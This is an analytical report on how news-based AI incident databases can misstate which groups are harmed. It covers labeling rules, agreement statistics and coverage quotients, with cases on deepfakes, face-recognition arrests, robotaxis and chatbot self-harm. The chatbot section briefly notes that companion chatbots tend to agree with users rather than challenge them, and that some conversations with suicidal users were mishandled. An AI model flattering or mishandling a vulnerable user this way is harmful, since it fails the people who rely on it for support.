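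The AIID's labeling rules can reinforce identity bias in news coverage. Its guide allows a broad label only if it describes a party's role in the incident, and warns against adding labels that merely happen to be true. A white man hit by a robotaxi would naturally be labeled under "pedestrians" or "road users", while women rejected by a hiring algorithm would be labeled "women job applicants". The rule makes sense for people looking for similar incidents, but it means men, white people and middle-aged people will often have no identity label when they are harmed.

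Unlike the unremarkable traits that get neglected, a political figure's role is nearly always part of the story. For a deepfake of a politician, the guide recommends the politician's name together with a group such as "public officials". A fake video of a female senator would then be counted as involving a politician, but it would be counted as involving a woman only if a coder looked beyond the labels. This could help explain why Bogucka and colleagues found political identity about as often as gender.

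The guide treats the United States as the default country. It advises editors to give the state for many local incidents in the United States, and the country for foreign incidents whose location would otherwise be unclear. The database's titles so refer to a school "in New Jersey" and a school "in Australia". A search for country names would find the Australian victims and miss the American ones, even though English-language sources favour Americans at the collection stage.

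A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be even when harm and coverage are equal. Suppose a database contains 200 scams, 100 with victims over 65 and 100 with victims aged 30 to 50. Journalists state the victim's age in 80 of the older cases and 40 of the middle-aged ones. The database's editors have a ready-made label for elderly victims and use it in 72 cases. They rarely see a reason to label middle-aged victims by age, and do so in ten cases.

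| Stage | Older victims | Middle-aged victims | Older share of those with a known age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the database | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Age stated in the article | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Age recorded in the label | 72 | 10 | 88% |

An analyst who leaves out entries with no age label will conclude that 88% of the victims are older. One who divides the 72 victims labelled older by all 200 incidents will get 36%. The true figure is 50%, so the same labels can make older people look over-represented or under-represented, depending on how the analyst treats the missing ones. From the labels alone, an analyst can tell only that the older share is between 36%, if none of the 118 unlabelled victims is older, and 95%, if all of them are.

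Counts of intersectional identities miss even more victims, because an article has to report every part of the identity. If articles give age in 80% of cases, gender in 90% and race in 30%, and these chances are independent, only about 22% of victims will have all three recorded. In practice the chances are not independent. A story about fake nudes at a school nearly always reveals that the victims are young and female, because their age and gender are central to the story. A story about a scam may reveal a victim's age but not her race or class. Counts of intersections will therefore overrepresent combinations that are part of a familiar story.

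One remedy is to record whether an identity is stated, inferred or unknown. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar system on the AIID for the technical causes of failures, which separates known causes from possible ones and keeps the passages that support each judgement. Doing the same for identity would let readers see how much of a result depends on guesses. Inferring race from a victim's name or photograph would fill some gaps, but the guesses might be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

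### What accuracy and agreement scores measure

Researchers usually test whether a model labels an article as a careful human reader would, which measures how well the labels match the text. In the example of 200 scams, a model that labeled every article correctly would score 100% and find 80 older victims and 40 middle-aged ones, even though the two groups had equal numbers of victims. The 98% accuracy that Bogucka and colleagues report also measures how well labels match the text.

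Some studies use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when one answer is very common. Suppose two readers check whether 100 articles state the victim's race, and each finds it in ten. They agree on 92 articles, but two readers who picked their ten at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

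Mengesha and colleagues used kappa to measure how well their program, which ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with three or four human raters. The raters judged whether each incident had the right subject and the right kind of harmful event for two questions, one about injuries involving self-driving vehicles and one about chatbots and self-harm.

| Judgement | Model and humans | Humans with each other |
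|---|---|---|
| Subject, self-driving vehicles | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Subject, chatbots | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Harmful event, self-driving vehicles | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Harmful event, chatbots | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model identified the subject well when it was self-driving vehicles and less well when it was conversations between US users and chatbots, where the humans also often disagreed. The raters never had to decide whether a victim was old, female or poor. But the low chatbot scores suggest that even a basic fact such as a user's country may be hard to establish from an entry. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check because it involved one model, one run and very few raters.

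Allmendinger and colleagues report higher agreement on who was harmed, with a kappa of 0.76 to 0.83 between two language models. Both models belong to the Claude family, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The categories were individuals, groups, organisations, society and nature, so a teenager and a pensioner would receive the same label. The researchers required a supporting quotation for every label, which guards against invented details. But if the same rule applied to race or age, victims whose identity the article omits would remain unlabelled.

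MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports the most detailed recent test of model errors. Two expert reviewers and eight language models classified ten AIID incidents by severity, cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The reviewers could use only the attached reports, so even their agreed answers would repeat any omission by the journalists. The reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

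The models did worst on the legal risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of the errors on this question overstated the risk and 57% understated it. With clearer instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at least as much as the two experts agreed with each other on every classification. But MIT developed those instructions on the same ten incidents and plans to test them on others.

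In an earlier check of the tracker, *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius traced some of the larger disagreements to thin or inconsistent reports. If journalists write less about some groups' cases, the models may misjudge the severity of those cases more often.

The tracker doesn't classify victims by age, gender, race or class, so MIT's results can't show whether models miss some identities more than others. Human coders may also miss some more than others. Paeth and colleagues found that differences in coders' cultural and personal experiences led them to classify AIID incidents differently, and that clearer definitions and examples reduced these disagreements but didn't eliminate them.

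A single overall score can hide differences in error rates between groups. In the scam example, a model might miss 5% of the stated ages among older victims, because "72-year-old" is easy to recognise, and 20% among middle-aged victims, whose age may appear only as "in his forties" near the end of an article. It would then find 76 older victims and 32 middle-aged ones. Although the model would have found 90% of the stated ages overall, the apparent gap between the groups would have grown from 2-fold to about 2.4-fold. Researchers could detect this by reporting the error rate for each identity category separately.

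## Checking the counts against surveys, official records and error tests

Even perfect labels would describe only the victims whom journalists wrote about. The most direct way to separate differences in harm from differences in reporting is to compare an incident dataset with a count that doesn't depend on the news. But such counts are scarce for AI harms, and most measure something slightly different from what the datasets record.

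### The coverage quotient

The comparison comes down to one division:

coverage quotient = group's share of the dataset ÷ group's share of the outside count

A quotient above 1 means that the group's share of the dataset is larger than its share of the harm. Women were 8.8% of the gunshot victims on the police lists that Kaufman and colleagues used but 11.0% of the victims in the news, so their quotient is 1.25. The quotient for men is 0.98. Dividing the women's quotient by the men's gives about 1.3, which is the ratio of women's chance of coverage to men's.

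Greater exposure or a higher harm rate would raise the outside count and the dataset's count by the same proportion, so exposure and harm rate cancel out, leaving the group's reporting rate relative to the average for all victims.

The larger a group is, the lower its maximum possible quotient. Black people made up 83% of the gunshot victims, so their quotient could not have exceeded 1.2 even if the news had covered no one else. Comparing two groups' quotients is therefore safer than judging one alone.

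The outside count can be incomplete as long as it misses the same share of victims in every group. A survey that finds one victim in ten in each group still gives the right quotient. If it finds one in ten male victims but one in five female victims, men's coverage relative to women's will look twice as high as it really is. The two sources also have to cover the same harm, place and period, and few comparisons for AI meet that condition.

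### Sexual deepfakes

Many of the deepfake victims in the AI Incident Database (AIID) are women and girls. Besides the school cases, the database lists 22 women in Silleda, Galicia, Spain, and a group of well-known female streamers. The exact share of deepfake victims who are women and girls is unknown, so the calculation here assumes 90%.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Almost a quarter said that someone had taken, created or shared intimate images of them without consent, or had threatened to share them. Men and women reported this at equal rates. If half the victims are men, the quotient is 1.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so a woman's case would be nine times as likely as a man's to enter the dataset.

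That figure is almost certainly too high, because the survey's total mixes several kinds of abuse. Threats to share images (sextortion) were the most common experience, and digitally altered images were the least common. Two earlier surveys found more female than male victims, and the 2025 paper suggests that a recent rise in sextortion of men may explain the difference. Sextortion often involves a real photograph and no AI. Women could therefore still be the majority of victims of altered images, even though the survey's totals for men and women are equal. The table shows how much this matters if women make up 90% of the victims in the dataset.

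| Women's true share of victims | Women's quotient | Men's quotient | Women's coverage relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Severity could have a similar effect. Women in the survey reported greater harm than men, and serious cases are more likely to reach a school, the police or a newspaper. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are victims, but 30% of the women's cases and 10% of the men's are serious enough for anyone to act. Women would then be 75% of the serious cases, and the ninefold gap would again shrink to threefold.

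Survey respondents can also report only the abuse they know about. A blackmailer has to tell his victim that he has an image, but someone who makes a deepfake for his own use can keep it secret. The site with the streamers' faces became notorious only after a male streamer was caught looking at it, and some of the women may not have known about the images until then. If women are more often the targets of this secret abuse, surveys will understate their share of the harm.

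Careless answers can distort comparisons between groups when an experience is rare. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), an earlier paper from the same ten-country survey, Umbach and colleagues found that 2.2% of adults reported being victims of fake sexual images. Suppose that 2% of women and 0.5% of men are victims, and that 1% of everyone else reports being a victim by mistake. The survey would then count about 3% of women and 1.5% of men as victims, so a fourfold gap would look like a twofold one.

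Surveys support the impression that young people are at particular risk. Thorn, a US child protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and about 1 in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. That is nearly three times the rate in the survey of adults, but the two surveys differed in their questions, countries and dates, and "nudification" apps spread quickly in the time between them.

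Teenagers can have a higher rate than adults and still be a minority of victims. If these two rates applied to the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 and the 265 million adults, there would be about 1.2 million teenage victims and 5.8 million adult victims, making teenagers about 17% of the total. If half the deepfake victims in a US dataset were teenagers, their quotient would be close to 3, even though teenagers do face a higher risk. In this example, the dataset would underrepresent ordinary adults the most.

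In the ten-country survey, which also allows a rough check on nationality, rates of image-based abuse were highest in Mexico, Australia and the United States, and lowest in South Korea and the European countries. Five of the 11 school deepfake cases on the AIID's page for adolescent girls are from Australia, which may partly reflect a real difference in harm, but the page has no case from Mexico. Because the survey covered adults and all forms of image-based abuse, Mexico's absence is only a hint that language affects which cases are recorded.

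Surveys of children suggest that the datasets contain a tiny fraction of these harms. UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol estimated in early 2026 that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes within a year. Jiao and colleagues found 316 incidents of sexualisation worldwide. Some of those incidents had dozens of victims, but that is far too few to explain the gap. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that sexual deepfakes are now common enough for surveys to measure them better than incident reports can.

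### Known wrongful arrests

No survey or register counts people police have wrongly arrested after a false face match, so nobody can calculate a coverage quotient for them. The best list comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the victims. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler, April 2026) names 14 people. The table gives the police force that made each arrest.

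| Year of arrest | People wrongly arrested |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Nijeer Parks (Woodbridge, New Jersey), Michael Oliver (Detroit) |
| 2020 | Robert Williams (Detroit) |
| 2021 | Kimberlee Williams (Maryland), Christopher Gatlin (St. Louis) |
| 2022 | Alonzo Sawyer (Maryland transit police), Randal Quran Reid (Jefferson Parish, Louisiana) |
| 2023 | Porcha Woodruff (Detroit), Jason Killinger (Reno) |
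| 2024 | Robert Dillon (Jacksonville Beach, Florida), Javier Lorenzano-Nunez (Phoenix) |
| 2025 | Trevis Williams (New York City), Angela Lipps (Fargo, North Dakota), Beau Burgess (Orlando) |

The ACLU's list is incomplete. The AI Incident Database describes how a false match in New Jersey in 2019 led to Francisco Arteaga's four-year detention, but the ACLU doesn't list him. *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* (Oladeji, 2026) reports the case of Jalil Richardson, who says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children. The count is also uncertain, since Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Dillon the fifteenth victim, although the ACLU's 14 already include him.

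The share of Black victims on the list has fallen as the list has grown. When Woodruff sued in 2023, the ACLU knew of six victims, all of them Black. In January 2024 the ACLU (2024) told the US government that every publicly known victim was Black. By that August there were seven known victims, six of them Black, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT*. In 2026 Yu and Wessler wrote that most of the victims were Black, but referred to Kimberlee Williams "and other white people". They don't give each person's race, but if "most" means more than half and "other white people" means at least two, between 8 and 11 of the 14 victims are Black.

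That is 57% to 79% of the victims. Black people are about 14% of US residents, so their share of the list is about four to six times their share of the population. They also accounted for about 27% of arrests in the FBI's 2019 figures, and their share of the list is between two and three times that. Neither baseline is neutral, since arrests depend on which places and people the police choose to focus on, but the comparison suggests that contact with the police explains part of the gap.

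Four things could have produced the rest: whom police search for, how often the software confuses people in each group, what officers do with a match, and which cases become public.

### Searches and software errors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from many companies. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how the first two causes interact. Someone submits a photograph, and the software compares it with a database of faces, which NIST calls a gallery. A false positive occurs when the software matches the photograph to the wrong person. NIST's formula for the expected number of false positives is:

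false positives = who gets searched × false match rates × who is in the gallery

The false match rate is how often the software mistakes two different people for the same person when comparing two photographs. The formula adds up the results for every pair of groups. A larger gallery gives the software more chances to make a mistake.

In NIST's worked example, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. A search for a person who isn't in the gallery therefore produces an average of 0.2 false positives for a woman and 0.008 for a man. Over 1,000 searches of each kind, that averages 200 false positives for women and eight for men.

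The mix of people police search for can outweigh even a hundredfold difference in error rates. If police used the same software to search for 50 women and 1,950 men, it would produce 10 false matches among women and about 16 among men. NIST generally finds more false positives for women than for men, so if error rates alone determined who was arrested, women should outnumber men among the ACLU's 14 victims. Only three are women, which the mix of searches may explain.

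Police searches and gallery membership may compound in the same way for race. Suppose police search for suspects from one group twice as often as for suspects from another, and the gallery has twice as many photographs of the first group. Even with identical false match rates, the first group would have four times as many false positives. A mugshot gallery contains only people police have already arrested, so past policing affects who is at risk of a false match. Dillon, who is white, had earlier arrests for drunk driving and a bar fight.

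The victims of the first six known arrests were all Black, but this is weaker evidence about the software than it seems because Detroit police made three of the arrests. More than three-quarters of Detroit's residents are Black, so three residents picked at random would all be Black nearly half the time.

Error rates differ by group, and the size of the difference depends on the algorithm. NIST found one algorithm whose implied false match rate was about 60 times as high for West African women as for East European women. For another algorithm, it was about four times as high. Error rates also vary with age. With one algorithm, about 1 in 72 comparisons between Nigerian women over 65 produced a false match, versus about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35. Biometric Update points out that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences.

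Group differences in search results can't be applied directly to another police force, because they depend on the gallery. NIST's gallery had 27,994 East European women and only 10,675 West African women. In one of NIST's results, searches for West African women produced false positives 19 times as often as searches for East European women. Given the numbers in the gallery, that is about a 50-fold difference per comparison (19 × 27,994 ÷ 10,675). The gap between search results would be correspondingly larger in a gallery with equal numbers of each group. NIST also uses country of birth as a substitute for ethnicity, so its figures don't describe Black and white Americans.

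NIST's high-quality photographs may differ from the ones police use, but false positive rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are good. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes this mainly to the software giving high similarity scores to different people's faces, and says that having too few people from some groups in the training data can contribute.

A more serious problem is that police often don't use a minimum similarity score. Many investigative systems return a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the eight most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the suspect isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so the false positive rate is 100% whatever the suspect's race or sex. Groups differ instead in how convincing the best wrong candidate looks. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so the 93% score for Dillon's match did not mean the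 match was nearly certain.

### Police follow-up and publicity

A false match becomes a wrongful arrest only if officers fail to catch the mistake. In at least seven of the ACLU's cases, police put the matched person's photo in a line-up, where a witness picked out the person the software had already selected for looking like the suspect. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. Kimberlee Williams was in Oklahoma when someone committed the frauds in Maryland, and her location-tagged social media posts could have shown where she was.

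These cases can't show whether officers check matches less carefully for some groups, because the list contains only the failures. An analyst would also need to know how often police discarded false matches for people of each race. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes a force that treated possible matches as grounds for arrest. A few careless forces could account for many of the known victims, and the victims' race would then depend partly on who lives in the areas those forces police.

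Publicity is the last filter and may be the most selective. According to the AI Incident Database, Miami police ran 2,500 face recognition searches between 2020 and 2024 that led to at least 186 arrests, and told fewer than 7% of defendants that they had used the technology. A defendant who doesn't know about the match can't blame it for the arrest. The link between a match and an arrest can also be indirect. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list, where someone ran it through face recognition, and police in two of the three counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized".

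She spent six months in jail, and her case became public almost five years after her arrest. Delays like this make earlier counts incomplete. Eight of the 14 arrests the ACLU lists had taken place by the time Woodruff sued, but only six were publicly known. The early claim that all the known victims were Black was true, but at least one of the other two victims was white, so the known cases overstated the Black share of the arrests that had already happened.

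Reporters and lawyers may have found Black victims first because they were looking for racial bias. The mix of victims could also have actually changed since then. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of US jurisdictions whose police use face recognition rose from 20% in 2020 to about 32% in 2025. If the police forces that adopted it more recently serve whiter areas, the mix of victims would change even if the software stayed the same.

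Most of the cases have become public through lawsuits or letters from lawyers. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a suit by a woman who spent six months in jail. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a claim by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that an uncorroborated AI match can't justify an arrest. Such rulings encourage lawsuits, so the number of known victims may rise even if police make fewer mistakes.

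Other cases may leave no trace, because a court can order the deletion of a wrongly arrested person's record. This happened to the man called "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). Deletion helps the victim but removes the evidence a researcher would use to count the case.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to estimate the total. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 face searches by April 2023, but state and local police, who do most of this work, publish no national figure. Only a few wrongful arrests are known per year. A log of every search that included the matched person's race and the outcome would do more to separate the four causes than more news stories would.

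### What crash reports add

For autonomous vehicles, unlike police searches, US law requires companies to report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes, which mostly caused property damage rather than injuries, rose 1.9-fold, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose about 3.3-fold over the same period, from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, which is 0.58 times the earlier rate.

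The vehicles would seem more dangerous from the crash count alone, even though each mile had become considerably safer. The same can happen when comparing groups of people. If one district has 3.3 times as many robotaxi miles as another and 1.9 times as many crashes, its residents suffer more harm in total but face less risk per mile. A city might reasonably care about either figure. The coverage quotient can't show this difference because it removes both exposure and the harm rate.

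The distances driven are less certain than the crash counts because the researchers extended industry figures and Waymo's published milestones to cover all of 2025. They still estimate a 91% probability that exposure rose while crashes per mile fell.

Mandatory reports also show how few autonomous vehicle crashes the news-based datasets contain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025. Federal records have more than 13 times as many crashes for 2025 alone. Severity explains part of the difference, since a scraped bumper may require a report but rarely makes the news. After comparing the AIID with California's compulsory collision reports, Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models of incident data are not enough to determine risk without expert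 judgement.

They also found an average reporting delay of 170 days. Delay can distort comparisons between groups if one group's cases take longer to appear. An analyst who compares last year's news with last year's official records may conclude that a case went unreported when the report is only late.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Counts of chatbot-related self-harm are much harder to check. Of the 12 AIID entries that Mengesha and colleagues matched for 2025, only six concern individual people. Three describe safety tests, and three are collective stories, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Both entries for 2024 concern individual suicides.

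Individual cases, which exclude the tests and collective stories, rose threefold, while the estimated number of mishandled conversations rose only about 1.7-fold. A mishandled conversation was therefore about 1.8 times as likely to lead to an individual entry in 2025 as in 2024. Counting all 12 entries gives a 3.6-fold rise instead. With so few cases, one or two more could change these estimates considerably.

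The outside estimate also measures a different harm. The AIID's six cases involve suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in identifiable people, while the estimate covers conversations in which a chatbot gave a poor answer. Most of those conversations presumably didn't lead to a death. Nobody knows how many people in each age group came to serious harm after such a conversation, so a coverage quotient by age can't be calculated.

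Surveys provide some information about exposure. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 12% of US teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional support. In another survey, 35% of adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. With about 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 and 140 million aged 18 to 49, these rates would mean about 2.5 million teenagers and 49 million adults, so teenagers would be only about 5% of the people under 50 who use AI for support.

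Most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers, so teenagers' share of those cases is at least ten times their share of these users. This doesn't show that chatbots are ten times as dangerous for teenagers, because the two surveys asked different questions about different products, and the adult figure looks high. "High-profile" cases are also, by definition, those that attracted the most coverage, so the comparison is biased toward victims who attract more coverage.

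Some of the age difference may still be real. Companion products such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. People aged 10 to 24 account for about 15% of US suicides, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so young people would probably make up a minority of cases if chatbots affected all ages equally. A clear majority of young victims in a database would need to be explained either by the products they use or by whose deaths lead to lawsuits and news stories.

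Race is even harder to check. A Pew Research Center survey in late 2025 found that Black and Hispanic teenagers were more likely than white teenagers to use chatbots. If the risk per user were equal, white teenagers should therefore be a smaller share of the victims than of the teenage population. The six individual AIID cases would be too few to test this even if every article mentioned race.

Companies have the best data. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people worldwide, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It didn't break that figure down by age. An age breakdown would let researchers see whether teenagers are as prominent among distressed users as they are in the news, although it wouldn't give them a count of deaths. They would also have to check whether OpenAI's detection software recognises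 suicidal intent as reliably in a 15-year-old's slang as in a 50-year-old's plain statement.

### When the outside count is biased

Sources that don't depend on journalists, such as complaint data, can still miss some groups more than others, and corrections for under-reporting often don't fix this. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, about 4,400 of which mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues suggest multiplying complaints about deepfake investment scams by about 20 to account for victims who don't complain, because Anderson found that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to an official body.

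Multiplying every group's complaints by 20 might improve the total, but it doesn't change each group's share. Raval found a 61% gap in complaints per victim, so if the right multiplier is 20 in an area with no Black residents, it is about 51 in an entirely Black area. An analyst who used 20 for both would mistake a difference in how often victims complain for a difference in harm.

Official records can be less complete than news reports. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), a study in The Lancet, compared US death records with three databases of police killings compiled largely from news reports. The official system relies on death certificates, which may not mention that police were involved. The researchers estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018, and that the official system missed about 17,100 of those deaths,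 or 55%.

| Group | Estimated deaths | Missing from official data | Share of estimated deaths | Share of official deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15,200 | 8,540 | 49.4% | 48.6% |
| Black | 9,540 | 5,670 | 31.0% | 28.2% |
| Hispanic | 5,170 | 2,580 | 16.8% | 18.9% |
| Other | 861 | 281 | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Suppose a news-based list contained all of the estimated deaths. An analyst who trusted the official data would calculate a quotient of 1.10 for Black victims and 0.66 for victims in the "other" group. She would conclude that journalists had overreported Black deaths by 10% and underreported deaths in the smallest group by a third, when all the errors were in the death certificates.

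The official data missed more than half the deaths, but the white share was almost right and the Black share was off by less than three percentage points, because the missing deaths were spread fairly evenly across the larger groups. An outside count that misses most cases evenly is better for comparing identity groups than one that misses a few cases from only one group.

The Lancet estimates aren't an independent check on the news, because the researchers used the news-based databases to correct the official figures. If journalists missed some deaths, the study could miss them too. But a newspaper report with a name and a date is strong evidence that a particular death occurred, so the official system clearly failed.

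News reports counted police killings well partly because deaths are dramatic and hard to hide from relatives, and partly because the authorities had less reason than reporters to record them. Wrongful arrests are similar in that the police hold the records and may not disclose them. But victims of sextortion can usually keep it secret, so an anonymous survey is likely to be a better source than the news.

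Two outside counts are more useful together if they miss people for different reasons. A survey of deepfake victims misses people who don't know about the images, while a platform's removal records miss people whose images circulated only in private messages. If women make up a much smaller share of both counts than of an incident dataset, neither omission alone is likely to explain the difference, and the case that men are under-reported becomes much stronger.

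## How large a reporting difference would explain the gap

Most AI harms have no outside count, so nobody can calculate a coverage quotient for their victims. An analyst can still work out how unequal reporting would have to be to produce the gap in the data, and judge whether a difference that large is believable. Ordinary news values could explain the gap if one group's cases would need to be only 1.3 times as likely as other people's to reach the dataset. If they would need to be 50 times as likely, at least part of the gap is probably a real difference in harm.

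### From over-representation to relative risk

Jessica Dai, Paula Gradu, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Benjamin Recht formalize this reasoning in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They consider a database where people report bad experiences with a single system, such as a vaccine or a lender's loan algorithm. The reference population is everyone who received the vaccine or applied for a loan, and whoever runs the database knows each group's share of that population. A group's over-representation is its share of the reports divided by its share of the population.

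The number of reports from a group equals the number of harms it suffered multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio. Dividing by the group's size gives reports per member, and dividing that by reports per person in the whole population gives:

over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ population's report-to-incidence ratio)

The part in brackets, which is the coverage quotient, measures how much the group over-reports. If the over-representation is at least β and the analyst assumes that the over-reporting is at most b, the relative risk must be at least β ÷ b. In Dai and colleagues' example, no group over-reports by more than 25%, so b is 1.25. If a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its members suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average person.

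The same division shows what a threefold over-representation would mean under different assumptions.

| Most the group could over-report (b) | Lowest possible relative risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 |

At b = 3, reporting alone could explain the whole gap, and at b = 4 the group might suffer less harm than average. The coverage quotient of 1.25 for women in the three-city shooting study would leave most of a threefold gap unexplained, while the 13-fold difference in coverage between infant homicides and sudden infant deaths would be more than enough to explain all of it. A sensible value of b therefore depends heavily on whether the group suffers the same kinds of harm as everyone else.

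Over-reporting here is relative to the population average, which includes the group itself. A large over-reported group raises that average, so the difference between its reporting and other people's has to be bigger than b suggests. Suppose a group suffers no extra harm but is over-represented threefold in the dataset. If it makes up 5% of the population, its harms must be 3.4 times as likely as other people's to reach the dataset. The ratio rises to six for a group with 20% of the population and to 21 for one with 30%. Reporting differences are therefore a much more plausible explanation for a threefold excess in a small group than in a large one.

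A reporting gap could also hide a difference in harm between groups with the same number of entries per person. If the gap were as large as the one Raval found for Black areas, one group could have suffered about 2.6 times as many harms as the other.

### The vaccine and mortgage tests

Dai and colleagues tried the method on two cases where they already knew which groups had suffered more. One was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The US government's vaccine safety database combines voluntary reports from patients with compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. The researchers went through the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived and compared 29 groups, defined by age and sex, with national vaccination figures.

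A few early reports can over-represent a group by chance, and checking 29 groups after every report makes a false alarm more likely. One of the tests accounts for this by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler who repeatedly bets that the next report will come from a particular group. If the group's over-representation is no more than β, the gambler's money doesn't grow on average. The test raises an alarm only when the money reaches 290 times the opening stake, so the chance of any false alarm across the 29 groups is at most 10%.

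With β set at 2, this test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it took 80 reports to identify the men and 302 to identify the boys. A quicker test with a weaker guarantee identified the men after 34 reports, on 22 February. The tests identified the boys later partly because regulators did not authorise vaccines for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

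The first published analysis based on a database of reports didn't break the cases down by demographic group, and later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues from this example that a breakdown by identity could have confirmed the affected group sooner. In their test, the researchers had some advantages that a real investigator would lack, such as knowing which side effect to look for. Because the vaccination figures gave age and sex only separately, they estimated the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the two shares.

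For vaccines, the researchers cared about the absolute rate of harm more than the relative one, and they derived a second bound for it:

lowest possible harm rate = (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

Here t is how often group members report when they have suffered harm, and f is how often they report when they haven't. Both are multiples of the population's average reporting rate, and t must be larger than f. If β is 1.5, t is 2 and f is 1, at least half of the group must have suffered harm. If f is as high as β, that minimum share falls to zero, because mistaken reports alone could account for the excess. The vaccine test uses β = 2 on the assumption that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate. News-based datasets need a similar allowance because some of the allegations they record are false.

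The harder test used 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants to three of the largest US lenders, split into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Harm meant being refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. None of the applicants had filed a report, so Dai and colleagues simulated three reporting patterns. In one, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances filed a report, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial position. Another reversed these rates. In the third, every refused applicant filed a report.

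The table shows the results of the betting test with β = 1.6, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports. The guaranteed minimum is 1.6 divided by the largest over-reporting factor.

| Who complains most | Largest over-reporting by any group | Guaranteed minimum relative risk | True relative risk of the first group identified | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 1.14 | 1.82 | 4,157 |
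| All refused applicants equally | 2.3 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 2,714 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 2.7 | 0.59 | 1.71 | 1,688 |

The guarantee was pessimistic. Under two of the three patterns, it left open the possibility that the identified group suffered less harm than average, yet the group's true relative risk was well above 1 every time. The quicker test did worse. When applicants with weak finances complained most, it needed only 271 reports but picked groups whose true relative risk averaged 1.05. The average was 1.47 at β = 1.4 and 1.58 at β = 1.8, so the 1.05 may be a quirk, but the bound allows for it.

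Race, sex and age did not affect who complained in any of these simulations. The chance of a complaint depended only on an applicant's finances, but some groups still over-reported by a factor of up to 2.7 because their refused applicants had different finances from those of other groups. Assuming a low value of b therefore requires believing that the groups are in similar situations, as well as that people in the same situation behave alike and that journalists treat them alike.

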